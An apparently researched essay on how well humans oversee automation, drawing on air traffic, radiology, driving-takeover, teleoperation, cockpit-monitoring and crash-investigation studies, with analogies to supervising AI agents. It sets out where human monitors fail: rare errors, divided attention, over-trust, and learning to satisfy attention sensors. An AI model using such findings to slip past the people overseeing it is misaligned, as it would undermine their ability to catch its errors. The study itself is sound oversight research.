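Two air traffic control experiments show that relying on automation can reduce how many problems people detect when it fails, as well as how quickly they respond. General Aviation News (2009) reported that Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple simulator with four levels of automation, and that those who had used more automation were less able to detect collisions after it failed. Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts. The controllers did better with the aid while it was accurate, but when it failed to point out a conflict, they were more likely to miss that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

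Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) found in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that more automation improved performance in routine operation and worsened it when the automation failed. These losses were most likely to appear where a system went from analysing information to choosing the action. AI agents are well past that point. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how often failures happen and how bad they are. If automation gains one unit of value in every routine hour and makes each failure 500 units worse, it is a net benefit only when failures are more than about 500 hours apart.

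### One supervisor, many machines

The arithmetic of divided attention is unforgiving. Suppose she looks at each drone in turn for 10 seconds, and a fault leaves 20 seconds in which she can still do something about it. With three drones she returns to each one soon enough to see every fault in time. With six, a full round takes a minute, and she sees a fault in time only if it starts while she is looking at that drone or during the 20 seconds before she returns to it:

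$$P(\text{seen in time}) = \frac{10 + 20}{6 \times 10} = 50\%$$

With twelve drones the figure is 25%. These are invented numbers, and they assume that she recognises every fault she looks at.

Robotics researchers often use a different calculation, called *fan-out*. If a drone can work alone for a time *NT* (neglect time) and then needs the operator for a time *IT* (interaction time), one person can serve

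$$N = 1 + \frac{NT}{IT}$$

drones. A drone that flies for 50 seconds between 10-second interactions gives a fan-out of six. This is a reasonable estimate for routine requests, but an operator who serves six such drones is busy the whole time. She has no attention left for a drone that has gone wrong without asking for help. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit on how many machines a person can *run*, and the number she can *oversee* is smaller.

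Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel with 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that they could redirect in flight. Performance was clearly worse with 16. But the participants' main job was to assign new targets, and the experiment didn't count planted machine errors.

In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, controllers caught 85% of conflicts with an average of 11 aircraft, but only 35% with 17. That is a steeper fall than the drone arithmetic would give for about 50% more aircraft. One possible reason is that a conflict involves two aircraft. Eleven aircraft make 55 pairs and 17 make 136, and the catch rate fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the number of pairs. The match may be a coincidence, since there were only two levels of traffic. If it isn't, adding machines lowers the catch rate more when they can interfere with each other, as coding agents working on the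 same files can.

### Do trained people do better?

The controllers were qualified and their task resembled their real work, but they still failed when traffic was heavy. This partly answers the objection that professionals, who have more at stake than students doing artificial tasks, would never let their attention slip in the same way.

Radiology is a better test because researchers can plant cases in real work. Fleck and Mitroff doubted the rare-target effect would appear there. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 a day, whereas the students in the tool search did 1,400 searches and answered in under three seconds. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists had found no significant effect.

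In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists at an urban hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in the test session. The comparison is imperfect because a false alarm in the test session didn't send a healthy woman for further examination, so readers may have flagged cases more freely. But the study used the same cancers in both settings, tested radiologists during real clinical work, and found a difference in the same direction as the student experiments.

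Other evidence is mixed. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, but suggests that its task may have been too easy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites work in which airport screeners missed targets more often when they were rare. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues detected no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Expertise surely helps people recognise what they see, but there is little sign that it protects them from expecting to find nothing.

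### Steering, stopping and looking back

In many of these experiments, participants responded only by pressing a key. The key press could represent either pressing a stop button or grabbing the steering wheel, so the results on noticing problems apply to both oversight by stopping and oversight in real time. These experiments did not measure what happens after a driver grabs the wheel.

In the studies comparing active and passive controllers, the active controllers benefited from doing the job themselves. A driver who lets the car steer is in the passive condition, even though she could steer. None of these studies shows that just being able to intervene keeps an overseer alert.

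People seem to have more trouble recovering from an automation failure when they haven't been helping to carry out the actions. In an experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people did best in normal operation when the machine carried out the actions. When the automation failed, people who had helped carry them out recovered better. A supervisor who only stops the machine never takes part, so she is poorly prepared if she must then finish the job by hand.

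These experiments almost never test after-the-fact review, because a trial usually ends when the participant answers or the chance to respond has passed. The closest case is mammography, where readers study stored images without having to keep up with a machine, yet still miss some of the few cancers that appear. More time will therefore not necessarily help a reviewer find problems when nearly every log is clean.

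A second reader can also discard a correct warning. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists read mammograms after an AI system had read them. They missed cancers in 45 of 1,760 readings. The AI had also missed the cancer in 32 of those, but in the other 13 it had marked the cancer and the radiologist dismissed the mark.

Even these readers gave their opinion before anyone knew the outcome of the case. Someone who reviews an agent's log often starts from the outcome, such as a missing database, and works back to the cause, and may also look for patterns across many runs. To test these abilities, an experiment would have to give people finished records and count what they changed afterwards.

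## Simulator and test-track experiments on taking control of a car

Unlike the key-press experiments, simulator and test-track experiments measure whether a driver who notices an error can brake or steer before harm occurs. Their results therefore apply mainly to overseers who intervene.

### Failures with and without a warning

Researchers stage these failures in two ways. In some experiments, the car sounds an alarm or shows a message, called a *takeover request*, and the driver responds, as in a Level 3 car. In others, the car drifts out of its lane or heads for an obstacle it hasn't detected, and the driver has to notice without a warning, as with partial automation.

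Both designs produce a *takeover time*, which ends when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. It starts with the alarm if there is a request, but after a silent failure it starts when the danger arises and so includes the time the driver needs to notice the danger.

In most of the experiments, the car signals the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, and only 34 of its 520 average takeover times came from conditions without such a request. When the same experiment tested both conditions, a request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster. Across all the studies, however, takeover times were slightly shorter without a request (2.40 seconds against 2.75), probably because the conditions without one came mostly from studies of partial automation, where drivers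 were already supposed to be watching the road.

### How long a takeover takes

Across all 520 conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 82 metres in that time. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

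The most reliable results are comparisons within experiments, because they change one thing and hold the rest constant:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, against less | +1.35 s | +41 m |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | +40 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert (few studies) | +1.19 s | +36 m |
| Visual task without a handheld device, against no task | +0.29 s | +9 m |
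| Second takeover, against first | −1.00 s | −30 m |

A handheld device probably slows takeovers so much because the driver has to put it down and move her hands to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use one if an urgent takeover is possible.

Available time affects takeover time for a different reason. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care. The average was 3.95 seconds in situations with low urgency, and 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most 8 seconds away or when researchers told drivers to react as fast as possible. The overall average therefore reflects both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to.

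Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of eleven studies for the finding that a longer time budget also improves the quality of the takeover. Liang (2025), in a paper on takeover time, credits this finding to Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, which did not measure quality. According to the earlier review, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. According to another review, 10 seconds is adequate.

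The average takeover time is a poor guide to safety because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. Suppose that drivers' takeover times follow a skewed (log-normal) distribution with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. (This standard deviation describes the spread between experimental conditions, and I use it only to illustrate the spread between drivers.) Half of the drivers then take over within 2.4 seconds, or 72 metres, but one in a hundred needs more than 7.7 seconds, during which the car travels 230 metres. The driver in the earlier example first saw the stationary lorry from 150 metres away, so a driver this slow would hit it before taking over.

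The published averages also leave out people who never responded. If 18 of 20 drivers take over after 2 seconds and the other two hit the obstacle without reacting, the reported takeover time is 2 seconds, but the catch rate is 90%. This matters most for silent failures, where no alarm prompts the driver.

Several experiments found that drivers under time pressure took control quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. In terms of the chain of probabilities, they acted in time, but their action was less likely to help.

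### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared people who drove with people who supervised partial automation. The supervisors made their first useful manoeuvre significantly later and closer to a collision. Drivers and supervisors did not differ consistently in how soon they first looked at the hazard, which suggests the delay arose between looking and acting.

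*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) examined that gap more directly on a test track. The 106 participants were Volvo Cars employees who did not work on automated driving or as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car, mostly at 70 km/h. The researchers told all of them to supervise the automation and said they could override it at any time.

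After half an hour, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, revealing it about 3 seconds ahead. Drivers could also have seen it earlier, from 14 seconds away, as they came through a curve, before the car in front hid it again.

At 70 km/h, the car travels 58 metres in 3 seconds. With the same braking as in the lorry example, it needs 25 metres to stop, so a driver who waits until the obstacle is in plain view has 1.7 seconds to start braking. Steering around the obstacle instead probably gives her slightly longer.

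The first 30 drivers received only brief instructions, and their car braked by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time during the drive, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. For the other 76 drivers the car did not brake, but the researchers prepared them better and reminded them when they became inattentive:

| Drivers | Preparation | Reminders during the drive | Hit the obstacle |
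|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two-page manual | Watch the road | 5 (31%) |
| 30 | Half-hour class on the car's limits | Watch the road | 7 (23%) |
| 30 | Half-hour class on the car's limits | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 (30%) |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle, even though they had been told in the class that the car would not detect objects on the road. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The groups are also too small to rule out that holding the wheel helps moderately, but seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the last group had their hands on it.

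An earlier failure did not make drivers alert enough either. In the group of 16, the car had drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the obstacle appeared. Six drivers did nothing about the drift, and five then hit the bag.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to mistaken expectations. The drivers were looking at the obstacle but believed that the car would deal with it. Of the 16 drivers who crashed despite the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Half an hour of smooth driving seems to have influenced the drivers who crashed more than the class did.

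The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so some may have reported high trust to explain why they had done nothing. Ten of the 21 who crashed also said they hadn't noticed the obstacle when it first came into view, although they were looking towards it, so their problem may have begun with perception. Looking away also mattered. Among the 60 drivers who had the class, 38% of those who crashed glanced away from the road during the last 5 seconds, compared with 7% of the others.

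In theory, attentive overseers should fail when harm is less than about a second away. These drivers had longer than that, and 72% avoided the obstacle, so lack of time can't fully explain why the rest failed. Many seem to have failed at recognition, the third factor in the chain. The same failure would affect a supervisor whose job is to stop the car, because someone who expects the car to brake has no reason to press a stop button.

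The result shows the limits of attention monitoring. Reminders to watch the road worked. None of the 16 drivers in the second experiment looked away for more than 8 seconds, compared with 11 of 30 in the first. But while a camera can detect whether a driver is looking at the road, which she must do to catch a silent failure, it can't detect whether she knows that she, not the car, has to act next. A manufacturer that treats "eyes on the road" as "ready to take over" would have counted most of the drivers who crashed as ready.

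Victor and colleagues suggest two solutions, neither of which their experiments tested. Engineers can build a car that doesn't rely on the driver to step in, or one that keeps the driver sharing control throughout, so that she has no doubt about who is responsible.

### Driving from a distance

A remote driver sees an outdated picture of the road, and her commands reach the car late. At 30 metres per second, a total delay of 0.3 seconds adds 9 metres to the distance the car travels before it brakes. Delay also disrupts ordinary steering, because a driver who turns the wheel and sees no response may turn it further, and the car then swings too far.

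Faster mobile networks remove only part of the delay. Using a real car, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, measured an average delay of 202 milliseconds from camera to screen. A signal's round trip over the network took 47 milliseconds, so most of the delay came from capturing, processing and displaying the video.

*Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) describes a 2019 simulator study in which 28 people steered around pylons, followed a winding road and parked, with an added delay of 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds in each direction. The round-trip delay was therefore 0, 300 or 600 milliseconds, plus 67 from the simulator itself. This study is the only reference that *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on robotaxi companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives for the common claim that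 research shows a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

Typical speed among the pylons fell from 20 km/h to 18 and then 15 as the delay grew, and drivers turned the wheel further. Only the longer delay made them hold their line significantly less steadily. The shorter delay made little difference on the winding road, and neither delay had a significant effect on parking.

The 300-millisecond figure can mean a delay in each direction, which clearly made steering worse, or a round trip, which had milder effects. Neumeier considers any round trip below 300 milliseconds short enough for trained operators. The study did not report crashes, and even its fastest course had a typical speed of only 53 km/h. "Dangerous" is therefore an inference from unsteady steering at low speed. It may be correct for a motorway, but the experiment didn't test motorway driving.

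The two meanings are easy to confuse because the delays that robotaxi companies gave the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey are one-way figures. These delays also concern remote assistance, and the office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for that task.

In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) counted crashes as 25 participants drove a simulated route with hazards such as pedestrians and rolling obstacles. The equipment had a delay of 413 milliseconds before any was added, so a strict 300-millisecond limit would have ruled out even the easiest condition. Adding 300 milliseconds rather than 100 led drivers to correct their steering more often. They also crashed 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the data are compatible with anything from 31% fewer crashes to more than seven times as many.

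Other experiments are more reassuring. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) describes tests in which 114 people drove in simulators with delays of up to 289 milliseconds and met hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. Jernberg and Andersson judged these delays manageable after a short learning period. Only three of the 88 participants who hadn't been told about the delays mentioned noticing a difference. But the hazards came at the same places on every lap, and one participant braked wherever a car might appear. Some people felt they drove best with the longest delay, which probably reflects practice.

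Jernberg and Andersson also found no agreed limit on delay in earlier research. According to some studies, performance starts to suffer at a delay of 170 milliseconds, while according to others, 500 milliseconds is acceptable for simple tasks at low speed. Much of this disagreement is to be expected, since a delay that hardly affects parking may be too long for a slalom.

Distraction may delay a remote driver's response to a sudden takeover far more than the data link does. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports that a reading task slowed reactions by 5.3 seconds on average. At motorway speed, the car would travel 159 metres in that time, compared with 9 metres for a delay of 0.3 seconds. But the distraction delays the driver only once, while the data link delays every correction she makes afterwards.

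### What the experiments leave out

People in an experiment expect something to happen, so they are more watchful than ordinary drivers, and the results exaggerate how well people take over. Repetition exaggerates them further, because drivers were one second faster at their second takeover, and 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled tested the same people under several conditions. The first takeover is therefore a better guide to real driving than the average of many.

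Participants also know that the researchers are unlikely to let them get hurt, which can make them slower to act than they would be on a public road. In the Volvo study, two members of the research team rode in the car, and two of the five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. The obstacle was also unusually difficult, because the car in front hid it until the last 3 seconds. For both reasons, 28% may be too high an estimate of how often drivers would fail to respond to a typical obstacle.

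Short drives bias the results in the other direction. Half an hour is long enough for people to start trusting a car, but too short to include the fatigue of a long journey or habits formed over months. A driver whose car has handled every obstacle for a year has more reason to trust it than anyone on the test track had, so she may respond even less often. She may also have learned where the car tends to fail, which would help her. For rare failures, the added trust should matter more than this knowledge, because she can't learn from a failure her car has never had.

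Most participants in remote-driving experiments are not trained operators, so the experiments probably exaggerate how much delay would affect professionals. Repeated laps hide some of the effect of delay. So does a steady connection, because delay on a real mobile network can change while the car is moving. Neumeier included a course with varying delay, but its layout differed from the others, so the comparison can't show how much the variation mattered.

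## Observation of pilots and drivers at work

Researchers who observe ordinary journeys can't choose when something goes wrong, so they see few serious failures. But they do see how people watch a machine on the job or on their commute, when nobody has planted a fault. This evidence comes from airline cockpits and from cars fitted with cameras. Pilots and drivers can take over the controls, so the evidence applies mainly to overseers who intervene.

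### The monitoring pilot

The monitoring pilot's job is to oversee the pilot flying and the automation, and airline manuals script much of her work. At set moments she makes a *callout*, such as "1,000 feet to go" as the aircraft nears the altitude where it should level off. When one pilot enters a new altitude for the autopilot, the other must look at the display and confirm it. On the landing checklist, the monitoring pilot reads out "landing gear", and the pilot flying checks for three green lights before answering.

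The script divides a long watch into small tasks with deadlines. It also exposes some lapses, because the other pilot can notice when a callout is missed.

The NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) examined how well checklists and monitoring work on normal flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit's spare seat on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from written procedure he could see, however small. He recorded 899, or about 15 per flight.

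| Type of deviation | Logged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Primary procedures (control, navigation, settings, communication) | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| Checklists | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| Total | 899 | 161 (18%) |

Dismukes and Berman call the 18% disquieting, but many of the deviations it counts were trivial, and some were sensible, as when a pilot dealt with a radio message and made a callout late. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often crews catch dangerous errors. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities. They also cite an audit of airline flights in which crews caught 36% of errors and a simulator study in which crews caught 63%, but those studies probably left out more of the minor deviations.

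Crews were much better at catching errors with visible effects. They corrected 14 of 18 errors on the mode control panel, where pilots give the autopilot its heading, altitude and speed. This figure is the closest to a measure of how well people oversee a machine. With so few cases, though, the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 91%. Crews corrected only one of 113 omitted verifications. The setting is usually right anyway, so a pilot who skips a check sees nothing go wrong and gets no feedback as the habit of checking weakens.

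Dismukes and Berman traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. Of these, 89% had no visible consequence, 2% led to another error, and 9% put the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct, such as the wrong speed or an incorrectly set system.

The missed callouts show why most lapses did no harm. Pilots omitted the "1,000 feet to go" callout, or made it late, about a third of the time. A chime sounds at the same point, and the autopilot nearly always levels the aircraft correctly. But the callout is meant for cases where someone has entered the wrong altitude, and in those cases the chime may not sound.

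The "unstable" callout works much like a stop button. If an aircraft is still too fast, too high or wrongly configured at a set height, usually 500 or 1,000 feet, the monitoring pilot must make the call and the crew must abandon the landing. Nine approaches were unstable at that height. One crew abandoned the landing and eight continued, though all eight stabilised the aircraft before touching down.

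### Noticing and speaking up

When monitoring, captains corrected 28% of the other pilot's deviations, while first officers, who are junior to them, corrected 12%. Berman could not tell whether the first officers noticed fewer deviations or spoke up less about those they noticed. In simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots who let an error pass most often said they had noticed it but thought it too minor to mention. The second most common reason was that they had not noticed it. A low correction rate can therefore mean that pilots chose not to speak up as well as that they missed errors, which fits the argument by Sterz and colleagues that an overseer also needs the right intentions.

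With the autopilot's modes, however, the pilots' main difficulty is noticing which mode is active. The mode determines what the autopilot does, such as hold an altitude or climb at a fixed speed. It can change without the pilots doing anything, and often the only sign is a new abbreviation on a display. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of experienced airline pilots in a simulator and found that they often missed these automatic changes. The pilots also often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves. They looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode display.

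Watching speed and altitude rather than the mode is reasonable most of the time, but it gives pilots less warning. The mode shows what the aircraft will do next, so a pilot who watches only speed and altitude discovers a wrong mode after the aircraft has begun to leave its intended path.

Berman's method could not reliably detect this kind of lapse. He judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, and a pilot can face a display without reading it.

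### Removing the second pilot

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied two ways of flying airliners with one pilot at the controls. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would fly the cruise alone while the other rested. In *single-pilot operations*, the whole flight would need only one pilot. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the risks of both for the agency in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

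AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) quotes the project's conclusion that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate equivalent safety with one pilot in current cockpits. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the loss of cross-checking, along with incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, among the risks that present technology could not adequately reduce. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA wants cockpits that can manage workload and monitor the pilot's health before it reconsiders single-pilot operations.

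This is weaker than a finding that one pilot is more dangerous than two, because the burden of proof was on the proposal and wasn't met. The second pilot can also land the aircraft if the first collapses, so the case for keeping her need not depend on how many errors she catches. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further and argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. But its members have jobs at stake, and EASA's conclusion covered only current cockpits.

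### A month with partial automation

Drivers supervising partial automation have no callouts to make and usually work without a partner. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) examined what such drivers do over time. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lent camera-equipped Volvos to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial-automation system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and the participants decided when to use it.

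Analysts then coded the video for "visual-manual activity", which included handling a phone, adjusting controls, eating and grooming. The drivers fell into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study. The table gives the share of motorway time each group spent on these activities.

| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
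|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12% | 17% | 6% | 19% |
| B (10 drivers) | 13% | 10% | 7% | 25% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15% | 19% | 32% | 34% |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. This could reflect growing complacency, but the data are limited because these drivers rarely switched the system on. Group A's figure for the last two weeks comes from one hour of driving with Pilot Assist, and group B's from just over half an hour, so a single long distraction could have changed the result.

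IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. This was true in the last two weeks. Over the whole month, however, groups A and B spent about 11% of their Pilot Assist time on distracting activities, weighted by hours driven, compared with 14% and 12% of their manual driving time, respectively.

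The evidence from Group C is firmer because it covers 26 hours of Pilot Assist use. Its drivers spent about a third of that time on distracting activities, and the share was high from the start. They drove more on motorways than the earlier groups and had newer software. Their training also emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the earlier groups' training had emphasised its limits. Nobody can tell from these data which of these differences mattered.

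Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. If they did so mainly on easy stretches of road, where eating at the wheel feels safer anyway, the comparison with manual driving overstates the effect of the automation.

The figures for hands on the wheel are even less consistent. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covered an earlier analysis of group A, which the institute later corrected for video-coding errors. The corrected analysis showed that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. In the newer analysis, group A's hands-off time rose from 0.5% to 6.2%, while group B's stayed at practically zero.

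### Learning the reminders

Most partly automated cars monitor drivers and remind them to pay attention if they seem to have stopped. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to these reminders during a month with a Tesla Model 3. The car inferred attention from small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing light, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of its Autopilot system for the rest of the trip.

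The drivers covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. IIHS found that the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% from the first week to the fourth, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to silence the first reminder before it escalated. As the month went on, they looked away more and did more things unrelated to driving around the time of the warnings.

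Escalations fell because drivers had become better at satisfying the sensor, which measured force on the wheel. A manufacturer that counted only escalations would mistake the fall for a success. The sensor was also a poor measure of inattention, since about half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

Still, the study gives some reason for optimism. People learned the rules quickly and responded to them, so a system that measured attention better might teach better habits. The serious cases were also concentrated in a few people, with one driver accounting for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Because Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour around the warnings, their results don't show how attentive the drivers were during the rest of each trip.

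### Crash rates

Even a distracted driver might be safer with partial automation if the car keeps its lane and distance more steadily than she would. Crash records can test this, but cars with partial automation usually also have automatic emergency braking, which roughly halves rear-end crashes on its own. Comparing them with cars that have neither would wrongly attribute the effect of emergency braking to partial automation.

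Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared cars that had partial automation and crash-avoidance features with cars of the same make that had only the crash-avoidance features. She used police reports from 17 US states on model year 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs. A ratio below 1 means the cars with partial automation had fewer crashes per mile.

| Crash type | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
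|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The rate of these crashes was a quarter lower on motorways for cars with the Nissan system, but the reduction was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centring mostly doesn't work. Something else about the cars or their owners must explain much of the difference. Headlights may explain some of it, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good ones, and the reduction in lane departures was larger in the dark.

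The comparison had misled researchers before. The insurance-data institute affiliated with IIHS reported early evidence that Nissan's system was preventing crashes (HLDI, 2019). Its later analysis of claims found no benefit beyond that of emergency braking (described in IIHS, 2024).

*Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, reports a more favourable result, with significantly fewer injury crashes in cars with lane centring. However, in the partnership's 2022 figures, as reported by Carscoops, cars with lane-departure warning and lane keeping had 8% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road, and cars that also had lane centring had 9% fewer. The benefit attributed to lane centring may therefore come from the simpler features that accompany it.

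None of these analyses recorded whether the system was on at the time of the crash, and this hides harm as well as benefit. Suppose drivers use partial automation for 20% of their motorway miles and it halves their crash risk while it is on. The overall ratio would be

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$$

If it instead raised the risk by half, the ratio would be 1.10. Both values lie within the BMW interval, so the BMW data are consistent with a system that halves the risk and with one that raises it by half. At that level of use, even a system that prevented every crash while it was on would lower the rate by only 20%, which is another reason to doubt that Nissan's system caused a 26% drop.

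A clear reduction would still not show that human oversight was working, because a car that rarely makes mistakes could have a good record even if its driver never watched the road.

### What observers change and what they miss

People who know that someone is watching them tend to behave better. The airline crews had agreed to let Berman observe them, and captains flew 37 of the 60 flights, though pilots normally alternate. Dismukes and Berman suspect that some captains took the controls because of the observer. Berman also had to speak up about serious safety problems, which happened a few times, so he partly acted as a third overseer. For both reasons, unobserved crews probably deviate more often. Judging by what drivers did on video, they seem to forget a camera more easily than pilots forget a colleague behind them.

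Observers also miss some errors. Berman was sometimes too busy taking notes to watch everything, and he logged more checklist and primary-procedure deviations in the aircraft he knew best. A second observer would have helped to estimate how many he missed. If two people independently log 15 deviations each on a flight and 10 appear on both lists, each has seen about two-thirds of the total, so the total is about 15 / (2/3) = 22.5.

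If Berman saw two-thirds of all deviations but every one that the crew corrected, the true correction rate would be 12% instead of 18%. This example is hypothetical, but the observed rate is probably too high, because a correction draws the observer's attention to the deviation.

The Volvo and Tesla studies have a larger gap. They mainly report attention and responses to warnings, and don't give the number of mistakes the cars made or the share that drivers caught. A driver who eats for a third of the journey may still look up often enough to see most hazards. A month of driving, like 60 flights, is also unlikely to include the rare emergency in which people most need an overseer. Berman saw no situation that demanded a very fast response.

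### Does a partner help?

There are good reasons to expect a pilot who monitors with scripted callouts and a partner to do better than a lone driver. The callouts give her something to do when little is happening, and the other pilot may notice if she stops making them. She can also catch an error her partner has just made. If two people each independently catch 70% of errors, together they catch 91%.

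But two pilots in one cockpit are not independent checks on each other. They see the same displays and expect the same outcome, and each may assume that the other is checking. In the laboratory, people searching in pairs still tended to miss rare targets.

In Berman's data, the other pilot made 63% of the 161 corrections, or about 101. Without those corrections, and with everything else unchanged, the correction rate would have fallen from 18% to roughly 7%. The actual drop could be smaller, since a pilot flying alone might check her own work more carefully, and some of the deviations, such as poor coordination between the pilots, require two people.

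No study here directly compares this arrangement with a lone driver. The cockpit results are shares of corrected deviations, most of them made by people, while the car results are shares of time drivers spent on other things. Pilots also have more training than drivers and, in cruise, often more time to act. A fair test would give the same pilots the same planted autopilot errors with and without a partner, and do the same for drivers with and without a passenger assigned to make callouts.

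Even in the cockpit, where pilots work with a partner, crews corrected only 12 of the 211 callouts that came late or not at all.

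## Investigations of crashes and near misses with a person on watch

Accident investigators, unlike observers on ordinary journeys, start from a serious failure and work backwards, sometimes with a record of where the overseer was looking in each fraction of a second. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work, looking for causes without assigning legal fault. Its investigations make it possible to ask whether the overseer failed to see a particular error, to recognise it, to act in time or to act well.

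### Almost ten seconds to spare

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was running BlueCruise, a partial-automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes. The table is based on the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

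| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 | The car warns the driver to look at the road |
| About 12 | The road gives a clear view of the Honda, 1,300 feet ahead |
| 8 | The car warns him again |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | He looks at the console screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | He looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered, and the Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph. With the same braking as in the lorry example, the Ford would have needed 74 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.2 seconds at that speed. The driver therefore had almost ten seconds to notice the Honda and start braking, but most of that time had passed by five seconds before the crash. Only his glance 3.6 seconds before the crash came early enough for a full stop, and he would have had to brake within 1.4 seconds of looking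 up.

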